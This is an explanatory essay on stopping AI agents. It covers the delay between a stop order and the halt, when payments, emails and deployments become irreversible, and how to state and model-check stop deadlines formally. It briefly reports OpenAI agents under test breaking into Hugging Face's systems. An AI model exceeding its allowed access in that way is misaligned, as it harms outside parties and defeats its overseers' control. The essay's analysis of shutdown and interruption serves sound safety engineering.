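# How fast an AI agent can be stopped, and what it can irreversibly do before the stop takes effect

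## The interval between a stop order and the halt

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, such as paying a bill, sending an email or changing a website's code, and a surrounding program carries them out. Companies that run agents usually have a way to stop them, such as a button in a window, a command at a terminal, or a monitor that issues a stop order automatically when spending crosses a limit. Some time always passes between the order and the moment when the agent can do nothing more, and a payment already under way may go through in that time.

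Whether a few seconds matter depends on what the agent can do in them. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of emergency stops from escalators to AI, Perez (2026) gives the example of an agent that liquidates an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Perez also notes that physics determines how long a train needs to stop, so regulators cannot shorten that time and can only set speed limits and distances between trains that allow for it. The work an agent has already started is comparable to the train's momentum.

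### How an agent turns text into actions

A language model by itself only writes text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the program that must surround it before it can do anything else. This program, which engineers call a harness, sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions specified in the reply (known as tool calls), returns the results, and repeats the cycle until the work is done.

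OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle for Codex, its family of coding agents. On each pass, the model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call (in OpenAI's example, a command that lists the files in a folder). The program runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again.

When people say that a model "sent an email", the model produced only a request, as Perez stresses, and a program with access to the email account then sent the message. The model may run on its provider's servers while the program runs on the user's own computer or a bank's servers, and stopping one does not stop the other.

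Joshi found in a small test of Crewroom, a desktop harness Joshi built, that a command can keep running after a stop order. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard stop order, 4 seconds into a tool's 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion" and sent the model no further requests. But the command kept running and finished what it was doing to the outside world, while the harness waited for it and then exited with a success code. This happened in all three runs. In one other run, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C while the model was still writing text, and the turn ended at once. These four runs on one harness show how a command can continue after a stop order, but not how often this happens.

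### A purchasing agent

A company might leave its purchasing to an agent that pays invoices, emails suppliers and deploys updates to the company's ordering site. In this example, the agent has 20 parallel workers, each of which executes one tool call at a time, and a dispatcher that hands each free worker its next call. To stop the agent, an operator presses a button that sends a signal to set a stop flag, a stored value meaning "hand out no more work".

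The company and figures in this example are invented. A stop order to the agent takes at most 5 seconds to travel from the button to the flag. The dispatcher reads the flag every 10 seconds and keeps handing out calls between readings. Once a worker starts a call, it can run for 30 seconds, during which the worker does not read the flag.

Now suppose that a fraudster slips forged invoices into the company's mailbox and the agent begins to pay them. The events fall in this order:

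| Moment | In the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour begins | A worker pays the first forged invoice |
| Someone notices | An accountant sees payments to a supplier that nobody knows |
| The stop order goes out | The accountant, who has the authority to do so, presses the button |
| The order reaches the agent's software | The signal sets the flag; at its next reading the dispatcher stops handing out calls |
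| The last in-flight action commits or is dropped | The last payment under way goes through, or fails |
| Nothing more can happen | No worker, queue or outside service still holds anything from the agent that could take effect |

An *external effect* is a change that the agent causes outside its own process, such as a payment, an email or a deployment. Adding up an invoice or drafting a letter that stays in the agent's memory is not an external effect. Each external effect has a *commit point*, the last moment at which the system can still withhold it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of the stop functions in six agent frameworks, uses the same boundary and defines an effect as executed once the tool can no longer revoke it on its own, as when it has handed an email off for delivery or sent the request that captures a payment. Under this definition, computation before that point does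 not count as execution, and neither does submitting a request to a checkpoint that may still refuse it.

An *in-flight action* is one that has started but has not yet reached its commit point. When the accountant presses the button, any of the 20 workers may have an action in flight. Either the system drops that action or the action commits.

The *stop window* runs from the stop order to the moment after which no covered effect can commit. Covered effects are those the stop is supposed to control. The window therefore ends at the bottom row of the table. The last two rows often coincide, but not when an action is still pending, such as a retry the program will make in a minute or an email in a queue. Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them.

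The interval begins with the stop order, so it excludes the time people spend noticing a problem and deciding what to do, which can be far longer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Perez's account, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A faster way for OpenAI to stop its agents would not have helped during those four days, because nobody there yet had a reason to use it.

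The measurement should also end at the last possible effect, not at the first acknowledgement. In Joshi's test the acknowledgement came immediately, but the command was still running more than twenty seconds later. A measurement that ended at the word "aborted" would have recorded a nearly perfect stop. Khan looks at the effects themselves but starts counting later, requiring that no further effect lands after the caller *observes* the stop. This is a fair test of a framework, but it leaves out the time between the accountant pressing the button and seeing the agent report that it had stopped, during which forged invoices can still go through.

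### Halting the model, the program and the effects

"Stopping the agent" can mean any of three things, and much of the confusion about stop buttons comes from running them together.

Once the model is halted, it generates no more text and so requests no more tool calls. In the purchasing agent, this would cut off new work, but the dispatcher would still send out the calls already waiting, and the workers would continue with the ones they had.

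Halting the program means that the harness starts nothing further, or ceases to run altogether. This is ordinary software, and Perez points out that ordinary measures will stop it whatever the model writes: an administrator can revoke a password, close an account or cut a connection. How one halts the program makes a difference, though. When Joshi killed the harness outright, again 4 seconds into a 30-second command, the command died with it in three runs out of three, where the politer Ctrl-C had let it finish. Even so, in 15 of 88 runs in the wider test, processes that tools had started were still alive one second after the harness exited. Joshi did not measure how long they survived. (Machinery standards make a related distinction between cutting the power at once and winding the machine down under control. The abrupt version is not always the safer one, as anyone who has halted a chemical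 plant would know.)

Halting the effects means that nothing the agent has started can still commit. Killing a process on the company's own computer may achieve this for a command running there, but it doesn't stop a payment request that has already reached the bank, because the bank's program now handles it. Perez summarizes the technical position by saying that halting an agentic system at one site does not halt the whole, and that effects already produced elsewhere persist.

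The stop window closes only when the run's effects stop. Khan argues from the documentation of agent frameworks that users have good reason to expect a pause or cancellation to hold back every effect of the run, not just stop the part of the program that received the order.

### Interruption in discrete time

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), the classic formal account of interrupting an AI system, includes no delay between the stop order and the halt. The paper examines incentives, asking whether an agent that learns from rewards would also learn to avoid or seek interruptions. For that purpose, it models time as discrete steps, in each of which the agent performs one action and receives one observation.

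An interruption in this model has three ingredients. A function *I* looks at the history so far, *h*, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether the agent ought to be interrupted now, for example because a robot has come to the edge of a cliff or because an operator has sent a signal. An interruption policy then takes over from the agent's ordinary policy; it might make the robot step back, or stop all motion. The last ingredient is a number θ, also between 0 and 1, which caps the probability of interruption. At each step the agent's chance of choosing an action *a* is

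θ·I(h) · (chance of *a* under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ·I(h)) · (chance of *a* under the ordinary policy).

When θ and *I* both equal 1, the interruption policy supplies the next action. No action is in progress when the order takes effect, because the previous action's observation has already come back and the next action has not begun.

The cap θ does allow a kind of delay in the model. It affects the chance that a press of the button takes effect at that step; Orseau and Armstrong specify that it is not the chance that somebody presses the button. They keep θ below 1 at first and let it rise towards 1, because an agent that people always interrupt in certain situations may never explore enough to learn the best behaviour. One of their schedules sets θ at step *t* to 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1); with natural logarithms, a press at step 1,000 would still fail to take effect about one time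 in seven. This delay comes in whole steps and is meant to protect learning, and every action still finishes within its own step.

One could restore the missing time by treating a slow payment as part of the environment, so that the agent sends it at one step and the environment completes it thirty steps later. Orseau and Armstrong's framework is general enough to allow this, but their definition of a safe interruption would still place no limit on the payment, because it constrains what the agent learns to choose, not what its earlier choices go on to cause. In their conclusion, they considered a related case in which the agent is told about interruptions in advance, such as one every night at 2 a.m. The agent should then also handle its current tasks so that the interruption does them as little damage as possible, which they wrote "may require a completely different solution".

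### Why real agents have a stop window

The step model leaves out, among other things, the time that calls take. *Held While Waiting (2026)*, a study of the computing resources that agents occupy while they wait, timed 50 requests to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and found a median of 4.23 seconds. The median was 0.97 seconds for 30 calls to two public web services, which stood in for tools. Real tools may differ, but if these services are any guide, the 30-second call in the purchasing example is unusually slow. A stop procedure still has to allow for slow calls, because nobody can choose which calls are running when the order comes.

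An agent's tool calls can also run at the same time. *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime for embedding agents in other software. The runtime lets independent tool calls run in parallel, so an interruption has no single "next action" to replace. Khan gives this as one reason stop functions can fail to stop everything an agent is doing, because many frameworks run independent branches of a task in parallel, and suspending one branch does not necessarily suspend the others.

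Finally, somebody else's system often carries out the agent's actions, and the agent can only ask it to stop. *Agentao* passes a cancellation only to the tools that support one, so the others keep running. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, treats a cancellation as a notice to the server that runs the tool. According to the protocol, the server should stop work on the request, but it may ignore the notice if it has already finished or cannot cancel that request, and network delay can cause the notice to arrive after the work is complete. Even where a server supports cancellation, the tool may still have to cooperate. The protocol's *Cancellation* page for its Ruby software kit says that the kit does not forcibly end a tool's code, so a long-running tool must check for the signal itself.

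Under the same standard, the server should not respond to a cancelled request, and the agent's side should ignore any response that arrives anyway. So if a payment service finishes its work just before the cancellation notice arrives, the supplier has the money, but the purchasing agent may have no record that the payment went through.

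## When payments, messages and deployments can no longer be withdrawn

A payment call by the purchasing agent can run for 30 seconds. Suppose the worker spends the first second sending the request to the bank and the other 29 waiting for an answer. If the payment order binds the company as soon as it arrives, a stop order can prevent the payment only during that first second. If the bank instead held the payment order until the evening, the accountant would have all afternoon to withdraw it. Banks, mail servers and software registries each have their own rules for when an action can no longer be withdrawn, and the commit point depends much more on those rules than on the agent.

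### Payments

Under Article 80 of *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), or PSD2, a payer in the EU cannot revoke a bank transfer once their own bank (or other payment service provider) has received the order, even if no money has moved yet. If the order is dated ahead, the payer can revoke it until the end of the business day before the agreed day. After that, the payer needs the bank's agreement, and the bank may charge for the revocation if the contract allows it. Businesses, unlike consumers, can negotiate other terms with their banks.

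A payment order becomes irrevocable earlier when the payer uses an intermediary. For example, a company might connect its agent to a payment initiation service, which starts transfers from a customer's bank account on the customer's behalf. Once the payer consents to the service initiating a payment, the payer can no longer revoke the order. The European Banking Authority (EBA) cited this rule when asked whether such payments could still be cancelled. An agent may need only a single tool call to give that consent.

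Under a separate rule, Article 5 of *Directive 98/26/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1998), the Settlement Finality Directive, neither a participant in a payment system nor a third party may revoke a transfer order after a moment defined in the system's rules. Even a bank that wants to help its customer can't withdraw the order after that. The customer may still claim the money back, for example in a case of fraud, as long as the claim doesn't undo the original transfer.

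The EU is replacing PSD2, but the rule on revocation will probably remain. The European Commission's original proposal, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 66 Irrevocability of a payment order* (2023), kept it in almost the same words. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the indicative date for the European Parliament's vote on the replacement, with most provisions applying from late 2028 or 2029.

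Instant transfers leave the least time to stop a payment. The payee's bank must have the money within ten seconds of the moment the payer's bank receives the order. According to slides from the European Payments Council, which writes the rulebook for these transfers, that moment coincides with the payer's authorisation, so all ten seconds fall after the commit point. If an accountant presses the stop button at second 3, the payment is still moving between banks, but the company has already lost the right to withdraw it. The payee's bank can still reject the payment, but the company has no control over whether it does.

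There is no closing time to help either. The euro area's central banks run a settlement system for instant payments called TIPS, which works around the clock, every day of the year, with no scheduled downtime, according to the ECB's *Information Guide for TARGET participants* (2026). (The ECB is the European Central Bank.)

Because ten seconds is too short to screen each payment, banks have to do their checks beforehand or separately. Payment Expert (2026) reports that a bank must offer to compare the payee's name with the account number before the payer sends anything. Banks also screen their customers, rather than each payment, against EU sanctions lists at least once a day.

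Card payments differ because the payee has more of the control. At *authorisation*, the card issuer approves the purchase and reserves the amount. At *capture*, the merchant asks for the money. Before capture, the merchant can *void* the payment, which releases the reservation. If the merchant never captures the payment, the authorisation eventually lapses. Many card processors also let a merchant void a captured payment until the day's batch is sent for settlement. After that, the merchant can only make a refund, which is a new payment in the other direction.

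All of these powers belong to the seller. The buyer is paying through the payee, so under Article 80 the buyer cannot revoke the payment after giving the payee consent. Khan's example puts the commit point at capture, which fits an agent that works for a shop. The purchasing agent works for the shop's customer, so its commit point for the same card payment comes earlier, at consent. The company may be able to get the payment voided by phoning an honest supplier, but if the supplier is the fraudster, the company can only dispute the charge with its card issuer.

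Getting a bank transfer back also means asking for it. According to the European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025), the payer's bank can send a *recall* within 10 banking business days if the transfer was a duplicate or resulted from a technical fault, and within 13 months if it was fraudulent. For anything else, such as a wrong amount, the customer can ask the bank to send a *request for recall*, also within 13 months.

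The payee's bank then has 15 banking business days to answer. It may say no because the payee refuses or never replies, or because the account doesn't hold enough money. A request for recall succeeds only if the payee agrees. With a recall, the payee's bank can agree on the payee's behalf if the law or its contract with the payee allows this. The bank may charge a fee for a positive answer, which can include any loss from converting the money to another currency.

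EU law also requires a bank to refund an *unauthorised* payment by the end of the next business day, but this may not help with the forged invoices. The company gave the agent access to its account to pay invoices, so the bank could argue with some force that the company had authorised whatever the agent paid. The Paypers explains that the reform of PSD2 adds a right to a refund for consumers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank, but that right would not cover a company that paid a false supplier.

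### Messages

An email goes from the agent's tool to the company's outgoing mail server, then to the recipient's mail server, and finally into the recipient's mailbox. RFC 5321, the internet standard for passing email between servers, defines when responsibility for a message passes from one server to the next. The sending server transmits the text and marks its end with a line containing only a full stop. If the connection breaks before the sending server has transmitted that line, the receiving server must discard what it has. When the receiving server replies with the code 250, it must deliver the message or report that it couldn't. Once the recipient's server has accepted the message, the sender has no command for taking it back.

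"Undo send" buttons work by delaying the message. Gmail, for example, holds an outgoing message for 5 to 30 seconds, depending on the user's setting. The user can cancel the message during that time, after which the button disappears. Some office email systems can recall a message after delivery, but this is reliable only when the sender and recipient have mailboxes in the same organisation, because one system then controls both mailboxes.

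An agent that sends email through a tool may have no hold period in which a message can be cancelled. The undo button is a feature of the email program a person uses, and an agent's tool often bypasses that program by connecting directly to the mail server or a bulk email service. Messages sent that way are held only if somebody has built in a delay.

### Deployments and deletions

A deployment puts new software where other people or machines will run it. For the company's ordering site, the commit point is when the live servers start running the new version. The company can usually switch back to the old version within minutes, but this restores only the code. Customers who ordered at a wrong price in the meantime still have their order confirmations, and any emails the bad version sent have gone out.

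Software that other people install on their own machines is harder to withdraw. Developers publish reusable code in packages on public registries, and other developers' systems download them automatically, sometimes within minutes. The registries restrict withdrawal because other software breaks when a package disappears. The main JavaScript registry, npm, lets authors remove a new package within 72 hours if no other public package depends on it, and under much narrower conditions after that. The Python registry, PyPI, lets authors "yank" a release, so that installers skip it unless someone requests that exact version.

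Neither measure affects copies that people have already downloaded. If a user has run the release, it may already have deleted files, converted a database to a new format or sent a password somewhere, and the registry's policy then makes little difference. The author can publish a fixed version and a warning, but people may not read the warning.

Databases have the clearest commit point. A program groups its changes into a transaction, and until it issues the COMMIT command, it can abandon them all and leave the data as it was. After the commit, deleted records can be restored only from a backup. If the last backup dates from midnight and the agent deleted the supplier list at noon, the restored list will lack the morning's changes unless the company also kept a log from which to replay them. Backups expire, and an agent with broad enough permissions can delete them.

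### Two definitions of the commit point

Khan defines the commit point by what the tool can still revoke by itself. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a study of approvals that lapse or change before an agent acts on them, instead uses what the system can still withhold. For an instant transfer, both definitions give the same moment, when the bank receives the order. They can give different moments when the system includes more than the tool.

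Suppose the company's outgoing mail server holds all external email for ten minutes. The agent's tool passes a message to this server, and three minutes later the accountant presses the stop button. Under Khan's definition, the commit point was when the tool handed off the message, so the stop order came too late and the stop has not failed if the message goes out. Under Santos-Grueiro's definition, the message is still in flight, because the mail server is part of the company's system and can withhold it for another seven minutes. The stop has therefore failed under this definition if the message goes out at minute 10.

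Khan's choice makes sense for testing agent frameworks, since a framework has no control over a mail server. The accountant needs the later point to know where else to send the stop order. For the purchasing agent, "the system" should therefore mean everything the company can order to stop, which includes the workers, the mail server and the ordering site, but not the bank.

The definitions also use different verbs, "revoke" and "withhold". If the agent's deployment tool can roll back a website update by itself, then "cannot revoke", read literally, would mean that the update has not committed even while customers are using it. Khan avoids this result by also tying execution to the moment when the externally visible action happens. "Withhold" avoids it because nobody can withhold an update that is already live.

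A system can also fail to withhold an effect while it still has time to do so. In Santos-Grueiro's main example, an agent prepares a deployment and the owner then revokes the only approval for it. The service that carries out deployments confirms that the software and its destination are unchanged, and goes ahead. It could have withheld the release until that last step, but it did not check whether the approval was still valid.

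Santos-Grueiro's guarantee does not cover information that has already been disclosed, and the paper notes that a system would have to control disclosure at the point of dispatch. A mail server can receive the whole text of a message and then reject it, so the email is not delivered but the other side has had its contents. Similarly, if an agent puts customer data into a query to an outside service, the data has left even if the service refuses the query.

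### Cancellable, compensable and irreversible effects

An effect is *cancellable* while the operator can still prevent it. It is *compensable* when it has already happened but a later action, such as issuing a refund or restoring a backup, can make up for most of the loss. It is *irreversible* when the operator can neither cancel it nor restore the earlier state, though insurance or an apology may offset part of the damage.

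Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* sorts actions by type. It classes financial transactions, deletions and messages as irreversible, actions in a test environment as reversible, and actions through outside services as reversible under conditions. This is a reasonable way to decide in advance which agents need close monitoring. But it is too coarse for someone who has to stop an agent, because a single payment can be reversible, reversible under conditions and irreversible at different times within a week.

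Suppose that on Monday the agent schedules payment of a forged invoice for Thursday. The accountant can revoke the order until the end of Wednesday, before any money moves. On Thursday the bank makes the payment. If the company's bank sends a recall that afternoon and the money is still in the fraudster's account, some or all of it may come back, less a fee. On Friday the fraudster moves the money abroad. The company's bank can still send a recall for almost 13 months, but the fraudster's bank will reply that it cannot debit the amount. The legal right to request a recall lasts much longer than any practical chance of recovering the money, so a list of official deadlines will make a payment look more recoverable than it is.

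If the agent had used an instant transfer on Monday, the payment could have been cancelled only for about as long as the request took to reach the bank.

### When nobody knows whether the effect happened

Sometimes the operator cannot tell which of these stages an effect has reached. Suppose a tool sends a payment request and times out before it receives an answer. The request may never have reached the bank, or the bank may still be processing it. The bank may also have refused or made the payment, but its reply did not reach the tool. The timeout is the same in every case, so it does not show whether the payment was made.

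Adding more confirmations doesn't solve the problem. If the company confirms that it has received the bank's confirmation, that message can get lost too, and so can every further confirmation. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. No fixed exchange of messages over an unreliable connection can make both sides certain that they agree.

The European Payments Council's *SEPA Instant Payments* describes the original rules for instant euro transfers. Under those rules, the payer's bank could not decide on its own that a transfer had failed just because time had run out, but it could send an inquiry about the transfer's status.

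The 2025 rulebook sets tighter limits. According to *EPC 2025 SEPA Rulebook Updates* by Mambu, which sells banking software, the payer's bank should have its answer within 5 seconds. If the clearing system between the banks has no response by second 7, it sends both banks a negative confirmation, and the payer's bank must have an answer by second 9. The previous limits were 10, 20 and 25 seconds, according to Payment Expert. Each order also carries a timestamp with milliseconds, which the ECB's *Status update on SCT Inst scheme* calls very relevant to deciding whether a transfer has timed out.

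These limits apply between the banks, and the agent's tool has its own timeout. If that timeout is 5 seconds, the tool will report a payment that goes through at second 8 as failed. Email has a similar problem. Under RFC 5321, a server that has sent the whole text of a message should wait at least ten minutes for the confirmation code 250, because giving up earlier tends to deliver the message twice.

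Duplicate payments happen when a tool gets no reply, treats the request as failed and sends it again. The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the tool attaches to the request and includes on every retry, so that the bank recognises the duplicate and pays only once. This works well in ordinary operation, but it doesn't make retrying safe after a stop order, because if the first request never arrived, the retry would make the payment.

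After a stop, the accountant needs a way to check on a payment without triggering it. An opinion piece in Gulf News recommends checking whether an instruction the agent had already sent is pending, completed or can still be stopped. If the bank replies that it has no record of the payment, the request may still be on its way. That reply is conclusive only if the request carried an expiry time, after which the bank will refuse it, and that time has passed. Without an expiry time, the accountant has to keep asking. The recall procedure allows for the same uncertainty, since the payee's bank can answer that it never received the original transfer.

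### The purchasing agent's commit points

The entries below assume a company with an EU bank account on standard terms.

| Action | Commit point | Who can still cancel, and for how long | What remains after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant transfer | The company's bank receives the order | The company, until then; afterwards its bank can only ask for the money back, for up to 13 months in a case of fraud | Fees, currency losses and weeks without the money; the whole loss if the payee refuses or has emptied the account |
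| Transfer dated ahead | The end of the business day before the agreed day | The company, until then | The same as for an instant transfer |
| Card payment to a supplier | The company gives the supplier its consent | The supplier, usually until it sends the payment for settlement | Days without the money, and a dispute if the supplier will not refund it |
| Email to a supplier | The supplier's mail server accepts the message | The company, while its own mail server still holds the message | Whatever the supplier has read, even if a correction follows |
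| Update to the ordering site | The live servers start to run the new version | The company, until the switch; afterwards it can only roll back | Orders, emails and changes to data that the bad version produced |
| Deletion of supplier records | The database commits the transaction | The company's software, until the commit, which is often a fraction of a second | Changes made since the last usable backup or log entry; the whole loss if no backup exists |

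## Stopping within a deadline as a formal timed property

Definitions of stopping an AI agent often contain no deadline. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as human operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions "at any point". The philosopher Elliott Thornley, as quoted in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), wants agents that "shut down when a shutdown button is pressed". Under either wording, it is unclear whether an agent that took 45 seconds to stop has passed or failed. To settle that, the requirement must specify a time limit, when the clock starts, and exactly what must be true when the time runs out.

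### A notation for deadlines

Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Ron Koymans proposed in 1990, is a language for statements about when things happen. Each statement is true or false of a *trace*, a list of events with their times, such as "stop order at second 0, payment at second 12". Below, S means that an authorised person or monitor issues a stop order, H that the agent is halted, and C that a covered effect commits. The sign ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then".

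The operator G means "always, from now on", so G ¬C means that nothing commits from now on. F means "at some moment from now on". An interval after the operator restricts it to certain times. F[0,45] H means that the agent is halted at some moment in the next 45 seconds, and G(45,∞) ¬C means that nothing commits later than 45 seconds from now. (The round bracket leaves out second 45 itself.)

MTL describes the requirement, and engineers can describe the system with a *timed automaton*, a type of model that Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in the early 1990s. It is a state machine with clocks that all run at the same speed. The system moves between states, called locations, and a move can reset a clock to zero. A move can have a guard, which is a condition the clock readings must meet before the system may make that move. A location can have an invariant, which is a condition that limits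 how long the system may stay there. For example, if a worker resets its clock w on entering the location Busy, and Busy has the invariant w ≤ 30, the worker has to leave within 30 seconds. A *model checker* is a program that searches all the possible behaviours of such a model for one that breaks the requirement.

### A deadline for halting and a deadline for commits

The most obvious requirement is a halting deadline:

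(1) G(S → F[0,d] H)

The property requires that whenever a stop order goes out, the agent is halted at some moment in the next d seconds. *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dong, Huang and Han, 2026) uses a formula of the same form to make robots respond in time to events they do not control, such as an alarm.

This formula does not require an agent to stay stopped. An agent that halts at second 10 and restarts at second 11 satisfies it, because F requires only one moment at which the agent is halted. The formula also does not cover work the agent has already handed off, such as a queued email that another program will send an hour later.

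A commit deadline deals with the email:

(2) G(S → G(d,∞) ¬C)

Nothing covered by the stop commits later than d seconds after the order. Here d is the *response bound*, the guaranteed maximum length of the stop window. But the formula is now too strict, because a single stop order would ban the agent from working for ever. It needs an exception for an authorised resume, R. This takes one more operator, U for "until": A U B means that B happens at some moment and that A holds at every moment before it. With the exception, the commit deadline becomes

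(2′) G(S → ¬(¬R U(d,∞) C))

The part inside the inner brackets describes the forbidden case, a commit more than d seconds after the order with no resume in between. If the accountant stops the agent again after a resume, the new order starts a new deadline.

Machinery offers a precedent for deciding what counts as R. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a robot whose safety logic stays in the stopped state after any stop. Releasing the emergency button does not restart the robot; the operator must also acknowledge the stop on a control panel. The paper takes this from the "no automatic restart" principle in the European machinery standards. By the same principle, a purchasing agent that restarts itself after a crash has not received an authorised resume.

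Meeting the halting deadline does not guarantee meeting the commit deadline, or vice versa. If d = 45 and the agent halts at second 10 but leaves an email that goes out at second 300, it has met the halting deadline and missed the commit deadline. In tests for *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), a system that relied only on acknowledgements accepted a late effect after acknowledging the cancellation.

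An agent can also meet the commit deadline but miss the halting deadline. This happens, for example, if its workers keep computing for hours after the stop order but a checkpoint blocks every effect they submit. Khan proposes a checkpoint of this type and claims only that it prevents late effects. A tool may keep computing after the cancellation, and a program waiting for it may stay stuck.

An agent can also meet both deadlines and still do irreversible damage. Suppose the order goes out at second 0, the workers pay three forged invoices by instant transfer at seconds 2, 17 and 40, and everything halts at second 44. This trace satisfies both formulas for d = 45. A smaller d would leave less time for such payments, but any d above zero leaves some.

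### A rule for irreversible commits

For effects that nobody can cancel, the company needs a stricter rule, counted from a different moment:

(3) G(Sg → G ¬Cirr)

Cirr is an irreversible commit. Sg is the moment when the *commit gate*, a component that every covered effect must pass before it commits, records the stop. From Sg on, no irreversible effect commits. The rule includes no time allowance because the gate stores the record of the stop where it decides whether an effect can commit, so no message has to travel.

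The rule depends on the order of events, so the gate must be able to tell whether the stop or the payment came first. Timestamps are a poor way to do this because two events can share one. Joshi lists a test that counted events in the same millisecond as coming "after". Numbering the events in sequence avoids such ties. Joshi's rule for harnesses has the same form as (3), but it forbids tools from starting, rather than committing, once the harness has accepted a stop. It therefore doesn't cover a payment tool that was already running.

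A system whose stop orders never reach the gate would satisfy rule (3), because Sg would never happen. Another rule, G(S → F[0,e] Sg), is therefore needed to require the gate to record each stop within e seconds. Irreversible commits can still happen during those e seconds. If a gate in front of the bank received the stop signal within 5 seconds, as the purchasing agent's flag does, e would be 5, and the dispatcher's readings and the 30-second calls would no longer matter for payments.

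### Counting commits with an observer

The company may care more about how many payments go through than when. It could require that at most k irreversible commits follow a stop order. MTL has no counter, so the formula has to spell out the forbidden sequence of k + 1 commits. That is manageable for k = 2, but k = 50 takes 51 nested commits. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a similar difficulty with limits on the rate of false alarms. Ordinary temporal logic has no arithmetic, so an engineer must encode the count in finitely many states or use a richer logic.

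An *observer automaton*, an extra component that monitors the model's events without influencing them, makes it easy to count irreversible commits after a stop order. When the stop order goes out, the observer sets a counter n to zero. It adds 1 at every irreversible commit and moves to a location named Bad if n exceeds k. The model checker then checks whether the observer can reach Bad. The counter can stop at k + 1, so the model stays finite.

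UPPAAL, a widely used model checker for timed automata, supports such counters directly. Its modelling language includes integer variables and C-like code, according to *UPPAAi* (2026), a paper on connecting the tool to language models. UPPAAL users need an observer for the commit deadline as well, because the query language does not allow nested temporal operators and the commit deadline has a G inside a G.

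### The purchasing agent as a model

The purchasing agent needs four types of component, each with one clock:

| Component | Clock | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signal | x | Resets x when the accountant presses the button, and sets the flag at some moment up to x = 5 |
| Dispatcher | y | Hands calls to free workers at any time; at y = 10, reads the flag, then resets y if the flag is clear or stops for good if it is set |
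| Worker (20 copies) | w | Resets w when a call starts, then commits the effect and becomes free at some moment up to w = 30 |
| Observer | z | Resets z at the stop order, and moves to Bad if anything commits when z > d |

The table does not include the language model. The dispatcher may hand out any call at any time, so the check covers every sequence of calls the language model could request, including very unlikely ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, warns that the randomness of language models breaks classical assumptions in the field. The randomness is a serious obstacle to proving that an agent will choose good actions, but it does not affect this bound, which holds whatever the agent chooses.

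For d = 45, the observer can never reach Bad. The signal sets the flag by second 5. The dispatcher reads the flag within 10 seconds, by second 15, and hands out nothing after that. A call that starts at second 15 commits by second 45. *FAOPs* (2026), a paper on bounded agent workflows, gives the general rule that the time limits of consecutive steps add up, while a group of parallel steps takes as long as its slowest member. Because the 20 workers run in parallel, they add 30 seconds to the bound, not 600.

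For d = 44, the property fails. This trace is a counterexample:

| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The accountant presses the button and the observer resets z |
| 4.9 | The dispatcher reads the flag and finds it clear |
| 5.0 | The signal sets the flag |
| 14.8 | The dispatcher hands a worker the payment of a forged invoice |
| 14.9 | The dispatcher reads the flag and stops handing out calls |
| 44.8 | The payment commits; z is above 44, so the observer moves to Bad |

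Every component in this trace stays within its limits. A tester who pressed the button at random times would be unlikely to find the trace, because it requires the slowest possible signal, an unlucky reading of the flag and a very long call to coincide. A model checker searches for such coincidences systematically.

This model would not limit the number of payments made after a stop order. It sets no minimum duration for a call, so a worker could finish a thousand payments before second 15. To prove that at most k payments follow the order, the modeller would have to add a minimum duration for each call.

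### Why a deadline is easier to check than "eventually"

Computer scientists distinguish *safety* properties, which require that something bad never happens, from *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023) explain in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* that if a trace violates a safety property, some finite beginning of the trace proves it, whereas no finite beginning can disprove a liveness property.

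"The agent eventually halts" is a liveness property, so no log can prove it false. Even if the accountant watched the agent pay invoices for a week after the stop order, its vendor could still maintain that it would halt the next week. A complete log of the first 46 seconds after the order, with no halt in it, would disprove the claim that "the agent halts within 45 seconds".

*Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) observes that a bounded response has many characteristics of a safety property because time moves forward. It therefore defines safety relative to conditions such as the progress of time. Without that condition, a trace could contain events at seconds 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on forever, without reaching second 1. The agent would never halt in such a trace, yet no finite part of it would show a missed deadline.

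The distinction also affects how hard a property is to check. *Reactive Safety* (2011) explains that checking a safety property is a reachability problem, which means searching for a path to a bad state. For a liveness property, the model checker has to search for a path to a cycle that the system could repeat forever without doing the good thing. *Why liveness for timed automata is hard* proves that liveness is harder to check for timed automata unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The observer allows a stop deadline to be checked with the easier reachability search.

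*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), on commitments that AI agents cannot break, proves a safety condition and a deadline as separate guarantees. The safety condition holds at every instant while the contract is open. The deadline clause guarantees that settlement or termination is *initiated* by time d. This is weaker than the halting deadline, because a termination that starts at second 45 might finish much later.

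### Models in which time stands still

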